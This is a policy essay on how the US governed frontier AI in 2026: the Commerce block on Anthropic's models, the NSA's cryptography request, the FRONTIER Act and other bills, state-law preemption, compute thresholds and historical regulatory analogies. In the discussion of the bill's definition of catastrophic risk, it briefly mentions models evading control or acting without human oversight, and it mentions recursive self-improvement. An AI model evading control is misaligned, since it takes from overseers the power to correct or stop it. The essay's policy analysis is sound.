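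Hoefer thinks the two sides were also applying different tests. In its defense, Anthropic assumed that a control makes sense only if a model lets an adversary do something new, while the government seemed to assume that a dangerous ability was enough, even if other models had it. Anthropic's test is harder to apply because officials must know what every competing model can do, but the government's apparent test could cover almost any frontier model. If officials were applying that test, they should have restricted similar models from other companies, and they reportedly had no plans to. This is a better reason to suspect the letter than the insults Pentagon officials were directing at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media.

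### The lawsuit and the easing

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, summarizes its argument that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" that might support it. Legion said that losing the models threatened its survival. It invoked the major questions doctrine, which was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the president's emergency tariffs. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

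Legion had to make these broad claims partly because the 2018 act exempts the department's export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Philip Karn faced a similar obstacle when he tried to export his floppy disk in the 1990s.

Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, having decided that adequate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which lifted the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 became available to the public again on June 30, after 18 days.

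Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, according to Transformer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had reported that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, even though Amazon took its concerns to him. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the letter, and its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company afterward. Neither the test nor the meetings seem to have influenced the outcome much. Legion lost much of its reason to sue once the models were back, as Daniel Bernstein had when the government stopped enforcing its encryption rules against him.

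The White House delayed another model without a letter. Around the same time, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this was not sustainable but complied until the administration agreed to a general release.

### A framework nobody outside has seen

On August 3, the White House announced that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final. It did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would begin using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, the White House still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People familiar with the matter told CNN that there was confusion inside the AI companies about which models the framework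 covered.

The next agreement was public but no more binding. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The audits are to be independent, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," reportedly by executive order (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026), and CAISI was renamed CAISSI.

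On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The intelligence agencies had not received the evaluation center that the cyber director's office proposed for them in the spring, but the official who would have run it now led the federal effort. By November CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), and CAISSI still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

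### The NSA's request

That fall the NSA also tried to influence what the companies researched. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

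The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times account and adds that nobody had broken RSA-2048, the widely used version of RSA with a 2,048-bit key. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

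On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They announced no pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Press reports, including Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026), said the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. The agency responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

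The NSA has no more statutory power over private mathematics than it had in 1980. Its request carries more weight now because the agency also decides which models are covered and examines them before release. A company that expects the NSA to review its next model has a practical reason to agree to its other requests. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after such reviews, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. His account relies on unnamed sources, but the delay of GPT-5.6 makes it easier to believe.

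## Proposals for a federal AI regulator, 2014–2026

No statute gives any agency the job of overseeing frontier AI, but proposals for a dedicated regulator predate frontier models. In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution. He noted that radio had led Congress to create a commission, and argued that agencies were dealing with robots piecemeal and without enough expertise. When drivers reported Toyotas accelerating on their own, the highway safety agency had to borrow NASA engineers to look for a fault in the electronics. Calo's commission would have employed such engineers, funded research, and advised other agencies, legislatures and courts. He did not want it to write rules, at least at first, so the FAA would still have regulated drones.

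Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, went much further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The agency he proposed would have sorted algorithms by how complex and dangerous they were, set standards for them, and kept the riskiest off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. Its jurisdiction would have covered a bank's lending model, a self-driving car and a hospital's diagnostic program. Trials are harder to design for a general model, which a customer may use for almost anything, than for a drug, whose maker has to name the disease it treats.

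In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI instead, with stricter rules for riskier uses. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release their models would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

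### The bills in Congress

Three proposals had received the most attention by December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

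In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they and four colleagues introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Proposal | Agency | Hook | Powers | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
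| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Mandatory testing before release; access to code, data and weights; fines of at least $1 million a day | No preemption |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, with power to write rules | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits; fines up to $1 million a day | No state laws on model development for three years |
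| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, through a new Under Secretary | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and spending | Published reports, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders to stop a model | No new state duties on developers in three areas |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to licensing, because a developer that skipped the tests could not release its model. But developers would only have to take part in the tests, since the bill does not set a score that a model must reach. It treats the program partly as a way to gather evidence for Congress, which would decide later on permanent rules. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and nuclear weapons experts. It also builds and promotes technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

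The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also use an *independent verification organization*, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

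Because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier. It might still be running a very capable model internally, which is one of the risks the bill is supposed to address. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Allowing increases makes sense if models above 10^26 operations turn out to be harmless, but ruling out reductions would be a mistake if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

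If a verifier finds that a company's newest model is too willing to help someone make a biological weapon, it sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a redacted copy. The bill fines companies for failing to report or for withholding access, but it does not plainly require them to make the changes the verifier recommends.

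The government can step in only if the weakness creates an *imminent catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If the verifier thinks such harm is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

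The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing the model, releasing it, or even using it internally. A provisional order would last up to about 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for ten years.

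This process would be much more orderly than the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, notify Congress within three days, and defend a final order in court. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter, however, cited military uses and emerging technology, and an official who gave similar reasons could argue that the exclusive procedure did not apply.

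The office that would implement the bill has a weak legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. The Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The bill provides no money beyond registration fees, which are meant to cover only the cost of registration. In November Trahan proposed revisions that would create an Office of AI Security, which may address part of this criticism. An office inside the Commerce Department would still answer to the president, as CAISI does.

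Other bills divide the work differently. One by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by statute.

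### The state laws Congress might displace

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. The laws share requirements for published safety plans, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial services department. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

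None of the three requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of mass harm. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

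Republican leaders have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike from a budget bill a moratorium on enforcing them, although Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had championed the moratorium. President Trump's order that December relied on lawsuits and funding conditions because a president cannot cancel a state law on his own. The House sponsors offered to use Congress's power to preempt state laws in exchange for federal rules.

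The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but it would have left laws about how people use AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office wrote in a document that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI's dangers cross state lines and that developers should not have to follow dozens of legal regimes.

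Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The American Civil Liberties Union doubted that the line between development and use would hold, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*. Under the draft, if a company built a hiring model that rejected older applicants, a state could punish an employer for using it but could not make the developer fix it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

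The FRONTIER Act preempts only new state duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of preemption. A state could probably still require developers to test hiring models for bias, because unfair rejections are not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since the preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation has argued that any preemption should cover only the specific job Congress takes on, and the July bill comes fairly close to that.

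The preemption clause in the House bill would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would not have to publish their federal safety plans or undergo audits for another year, and verifiers could not begin until rules had been written and licenses issued. California would have to stop enforcing its own requirement for safety plans at once, leaving a gap like the one in electricity regulation between 1927 and 1935. Congress could avoid this by letting each state law lapse only when the matching federal duty began. The House bill also sets no end date for preemption, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

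State attorneys general who signed up could sue under the federal rules. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported a similar provision in the June draft. An administration friendly to a company could use such a provision to delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

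### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes *reverse federalism*, in which Congress would copy the provisions shared by the three state laws into a federal law and preempt state laws on the same risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as children's safety and energy. The House bills already follow this pattern to some extent. The June draft had the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, and the July bill has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's.

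OpenAI also wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once the center has enough staff, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before they go on sale. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This regulator would be much weaker than the one Altman asked for in 2023, which could have revoked licenses.

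In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the title of OpenAI's paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. With about 30 staff, CAISI would probably miss many deadlines. Khan also warns that Congress can preempt state laws with one vote, while the tests meant to replace them will take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that improves AI with less and less human help, yet OpenAI makes tracking it a priority. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come once the federal framework is in place, so Khan's warning depends on whether "in place" means that the law has passed or that the tests work.

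Anthropic published a different plan eight days later. Khan describes it as modeled on the FAA, with the government able to block or reverse a release after a failed test. Both companies support mandatory testing, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

### The case against licensing

The Trump administration mainly argues that getting permission takes time and that the United States is in a race with China. The White House science office said after the June order that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation. Delay is a real drawback, as the NRC's slow reviews of new designs show. But Anthropic and OpenAI faced delays in 2026 even without a licensing law.

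Other opponents think licensing would help the largest companies, which was also David Sacks's reason for the June order's clause against it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, told followers that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them. Khan makes a narrower version of this argument about OpenAI's plan, which exempts small firms but charges them what she calls a toll when they reach the frontier. Trump has argued nearly the reverse. In a September post quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Strong rules could entrench the leading companies or ruin them, though probably not both, depending on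 the cost of compliance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would not work even if officials ran it honestly. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it without a license. Licensing would also make the public depend on a few approved models, and a flaw in one would spread to every product built on it. They preferred protecting likely targets of attack, such as computer networks. Their argument is strongest for abilities that are already a few years old. Licensing could still delay the newest ones, which only a few companies can afford to develop, and give defenders time to prepare.

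Licensing also faces a constitutional objection that no court has settled. A company that publishes a model's weights could argue, as Daniel Bernstein did about his encryption program, that requiring a license is a prior restraint on speech. The objection is weaker for a company that sells access and keeps its weights secret, since it publishes no code.

### The select committee and the new Congress

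Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and several senators want a special committee on AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create one with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He wrote after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a similar panel in late September, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

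John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, during the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. He also asked for independent evaluation of models and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants one committee for both houses, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

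Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee under the Republican majority, opposes a select committee. Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while standing committees like Commerce write the bills, so a new one could compete with them or duplicate their hearings. Hickenlooper expects a select committee to complement the standing committees. With its own staff, it could learn the subject faster than committees that also handle shipping and television. But unless the Senate gave it power over legislation, its proposals would still have to pass through the committees that its supporters find too slow.

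All pending bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September. The act probably has the best chance in the House, because its sponsors come from both parties and Trahan will be in the majority. Preemption is the main difficulty. Many Democrats would prefer a bill without it, but it is the provision most likely to attract Republicans and the president.

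The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids that dispute but faces a harder one with the White House, whose June order disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. The two senators pressed unsuccessfully for a vote in September. Broader Senate talks between the parties had also stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026).

In his letter, Hickenlooper put the possible Democratic majority at 56 Senate seats. Most bills there need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would still have to join. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. In the same September post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies on audits and internal controls. A bill that made those promises enforceable and limited state laws would be easier for him to sign than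 one that let an agency block a release.

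## How closely the earlier cases match frontier AI

One agency could oversee all of radio, and another all of atomic energy, because each technology required something the agency could regulate. Nobody could use radio without transmitting or build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. For frontier AI, the candidates are computation, model weights and the small number of companies at the frontier. Most of the leading bills in Congress would identify frontier AI by the amount of computation a developer uses in training.

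### Does AI have anything like uranium?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) argues for basing regulation on the computation used to train a model. Regulators would ideally act on what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training it. Computation gives officials a rough measure of capability in advance. Frontier training also needs enormous data centers with the newest chips, so Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies. The chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment: many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods he counts. A government could therefore withhold chips from a developer that broke the rules, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could take back a hospital's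 cobalt.

Belfield concedes that his case would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less computation, and they keep finding them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If it falls 3-fold a year, chips that need 116 days to train a model today could train an equally able one in about 34 hours four years from now. At 60-fold a year, the same chips would need about 46 minutes after two years. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium, even though designers learned to use less.

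A fixed threshold can keep covering the newest models while models with older but still dangerous abilities fall below it. Lowering the threshold every year would bring in more and more small developers. Officials probably could not solve this by slowing algorithmic research either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on computation would slow it dramatically.

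Developers can also get around a threshold today by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. Another way is to let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which often improves its answers. Every threshold rule that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined applies to training and puts no duty on this later computation.

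Thresholds in dollars have the same weakness. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so it exaggerates the fall in cost, but the bill still would not have covered the model.

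Model weights resemble plutonium in one respect, since nobody can run a model without them. While a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the government can cut off every user in a few hours, as it did with Fable 5. But anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and someone who downloads them needs only enough chips to run the model. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even supporters of controls on computing hardware accept two limits to the comparison with uranium: chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

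Frontier AI has few developers, which makes it easier to supervise than radio was in 1927, when regulators faced 732 broadcasting stations. But less advanced AI has more developers, and a US agency cannot license a foreign company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

Frontier AI also lacks the interference problem that made broadcasters want a regulator. Two models can run side by side without disrupting each other, so a developer's product works whether or not its rivals have licenses.

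### One model under four kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it from its own servers. A year later it publishes the weights. A startup downloads them, fine-tunes the model on medical records, and sells hospitals a program that reads nurses' notes and warns doctors which patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

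Congress could write four kinds of rule. A radio-style rule would require a license to run or release a frontier model. An atomic-style rule would require permission to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and to transfer its weights. A use-based rule would leave each agency to apply its own law. An export-style rule would require a license to give foreigners access.

| Rule | New model on the company's servers | Published copy | Hospital program |
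|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-style | Covered, with conditions and renewals | Covers the release, but not most later users in practice | Covered only if each vendor or hospital needs a license |
| Atomic-style | Covered before training starts | Can forbid the release, but cannot recall copies | Missed, because fine-tuning stays under the threshold |
| Use-based | Missed until someone uses it in a regulated field | Missed in the same way | Covered if it counts as a medical device |
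| Export-style | Covers foreign access, if using a model is an export | Mostly exempt once public | Missed unless the vendor sells it abroad |

The radio-style rule works well for the company's own service. Once the model is published, though, the regulator would have to find thousands of people running copies in private. Radio inspectors could find an unlicensed station by listening for it, but a model running in an office gives off no comparable signal. The regulator would also have to decide whether the sepsis program needs a license. If it does, an AI commission would be reviewing medical software. Otherwise, the commission would have no authority over the product most likely to affect a patient.

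The atomic-style rule applies earliest, so only it could prevent a danger that arises inside the company before release. But officials would know the least at that stage, because they would be judging a plan to train a model. A ban on holding the weights would cover the startup, but also every student who had downloaded the file.

Use-based regulation protects the patient best. The FDA can ask how often the program misses sepsis and how often it raises a false alarm, which a general test of the model would not measure. But the startup might avoid FDA review by claiming an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for some software that gives doctors advice they can check for themselves. No agency's ordinary work includes checking whether the published copy would help a stranger attack a water company.

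Export rules generally exclude published software and technology, with some exceptions. The government could therefore restrict the weights while they were secret but would have little control once anyone could download them. The State Department made a similar distinction between Philip Karn's textbook and his floppy disk.

All four rules are weakest once a model's weights are published. An agency that licenses a radio station by mistake can revoke the license, and the Atomic Energy Commission could demand its material back. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, so a government that wants to control them has to act before release. After that, it has to rely on prosecuting people who misuse the model and protecting likely targets.

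### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

The analogy with atomic energy has attracted the most research. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Critics of the analogy say AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies build it, and software is hard to detect. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models in one index. By contrast, the government already owned the atomic energy program in 1946, so Congress only had to keep it in government hands.

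Hatz's central finding is that much of this research does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear history as a warning. According to one work, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and a similar plan for AI might fail for the same reason. Others cite nuclear history to show that leaders once seriously considered drastic ideas, such as an international monopoly on dangerous materials.

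Her review probably makes the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is, because she included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations. That left out people who simply dismissed the comparison. She also reports her authors' warning that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know what other policies would have done.

The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic. They recommend that developers prove their risks are below a set limit, as reactor owners must, and that they report accidents and near misses. Some also look to nuclear liability law, but the Price-Anderson Act is a doubtful model because it weakened insurers' reason to inspect.

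### Who should be in charge?

Advocates of a single technology regulator can point to flaws that many products share. If the sepsis program fails because of an error in the underlying model, a bank's program built on the same model may fail too, and two agencies would have to find the error separately. A single agency could find it once and hire experts that smaller offices could not attract. But it would also inherit disputes about lending, medicine and schools, which it would understand less well than the agencies already handling them. Senator Ervin's privacy board faced the same objection in 1974. Limiting the agency to testing models would avoid most of these disputes, but it would no longer regulate everything AI does.

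Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it applied common carrier rules to broadband in 2015, prefers to spread AI oversight across government so that it is as widespread as AI. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, he compares regulating the technology itself to "regulating the wind" and says that the country regulated railroads' rates and worker safety, not their tracks and switches.

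Wheeler is right that harms from a lending model and a sepsis program call for different knowledge. But his history leaves out the inspection of locomotive boilers and the licensing of radio transmitters. He also wrote at a time when he could say that human-like AI was advancing more slowly than feared. His approach doesn't obviously cover a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, because such a model is dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use.

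A narrow frontier regulator would fill that place and leave products to the existing agencies. In Belfield's version, companies would first notify the government of large training runs, secure their weights and report on their data centers. Regulators could later require approval before training or release. Winter and Bullock propose a smaller start, with reporting rules, whistleblower protections and a permanent, better-funded CAISI, so that officials have expertise before they need stronger powers. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

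They argue for waiting because lawmakers predict technology badly. Personal computers, for example, soon made Congress's 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete. They would also let an agency define "frontier model," because it can update a definition faster than Congress can. Opponents can reply that an agency with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Because of this concern, Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But a regulator that can only collect reports could not have stopped the company in the example from publishing its weights.

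Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have less confidence in control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to change society greatly but think people and organizations will set the pace. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense. This would include patching hospital computers and preparing for outbreaks, which would help no matter who built the dangerous model. Resilience is therefore the only one of the four approaches that does much about the published copy.

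Resilience has limits too. A hospital can patch its software in days, but developing a vaccine against a new virus takes months. If AI also speeds up AI research, new dangers may arrive faster than institutions can adapt, a possibility that Kapoor and his coauthors take seriously. The case for resilience therefore does not rule out a frontier regulator that could give defenders more time.

### When agencies share a subject

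Without a single regulator, several agencies would have authority over related things. Administrative reformers usually treat this as waste, but the political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article that duplication can make government more reliable, just as backup systems make an airplane safer. If two inspectors each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred will get past both.

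This argument is weakest in assuming that the two inspectors are independent. If both rely on the developer's own tests, they will probably miss the same things. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, also argues that backups can cause failures. In the Fermi 1 reactor, for example, the plate that blocked the coolant was an extra safety device.

Landau relied mostly on engineering. In a 1985 book, Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transit in three metropolitan areas and found some support for it. Rival planning agencies around Minneapolis, for instance, gave state legislators competing analyses to compare. AI has one small example as well, in which OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British testing institute, but not CAISI, with finding weaknesses in their models.

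The law professor Jacob Gersen studied how statutes create overlaps in agency authority and what he called underlaps, where it is unclear whether any agency has authority. In a 2007 article, he argued that Congress can use overlaps to make agencies compete and develop expertise. His main case was *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). The Attorney General had used his power over controlled substances to try to stop Oregon doctors from prescribing lethal drugs to dying patients who asked for them. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because Congress had given medical judgments under the drug law to the health secretary. The ruling is better evidence that courts will enforce the boundaries between agencies than that competition improves policy. Underlaps can do more harm, since each agency may wait for another to act. A product can go unreviewed, as the Kentucky bluegrass did at the Agriculture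 Department.

In a 2012 article, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi found that Congress often gives several agencies authority over the same problem. They recommended formal consultation, written agreements and joint rules more often than merging agencies. Food safety shows why coordination matters. The FDA oversees a frozen cheese pizza, while the Agriculture Department oversees a pepperoni one. In 2010, two Iowa farms recalled about half a billion eggs after a salmonella outbreak. The Wall Street Journal reported that Agriculture Department graders had noticed sanitary problems at one of the farms but had not told the FDA, which was responsible for the safety of eggs in the shell.

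Freeman and Rossi's strongest example of successful coordination is a set of car standards that the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency issued together in 2010. The first agency regulated greenhouse gases and the second regulated fuel economy under separate laws, but a manufacturer could meet both sets of standards, and California's, with a single fleet. Freeman had worked on the policy in the White House, so she was not a neutral observer. The White House was also pushing both agencies hard, and the federal government had just rescued two of the largest carmakers. Coordination made the rules consistent but did not protect them from a change of president. In 2020 the same two agencies weakened the standards through a joint rule.

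For the sepsis program, a frontier regulator would need a duty to tell the FDA about flaws it found in the underlying model, and the FDA would need a duty to tell the regulator about hospital failures that might affect other products. Without these duties, either agency could fail to pass on what it knew, as the egg graders did.

### What the courts would allow

Until 2026 Congress could hope to protect an AI regulator from political pressure by making it an independent commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that this protection violated the Constitution and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice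 Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises the president's executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Courts are therefore much less likely to rule against the president over his 2025 dismissal of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

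Congress could still give an AI commission staggered terms, members from both parties and Senate confirmation. It could also require a quorum, or four votes out of five to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could limit a president's control but might leave the agency slow or unable to act. They would do more to prevent a hasty order to shut down a model than to make a reluctant commission issue a necessary one, because the president could dismiss members who wanted to act.

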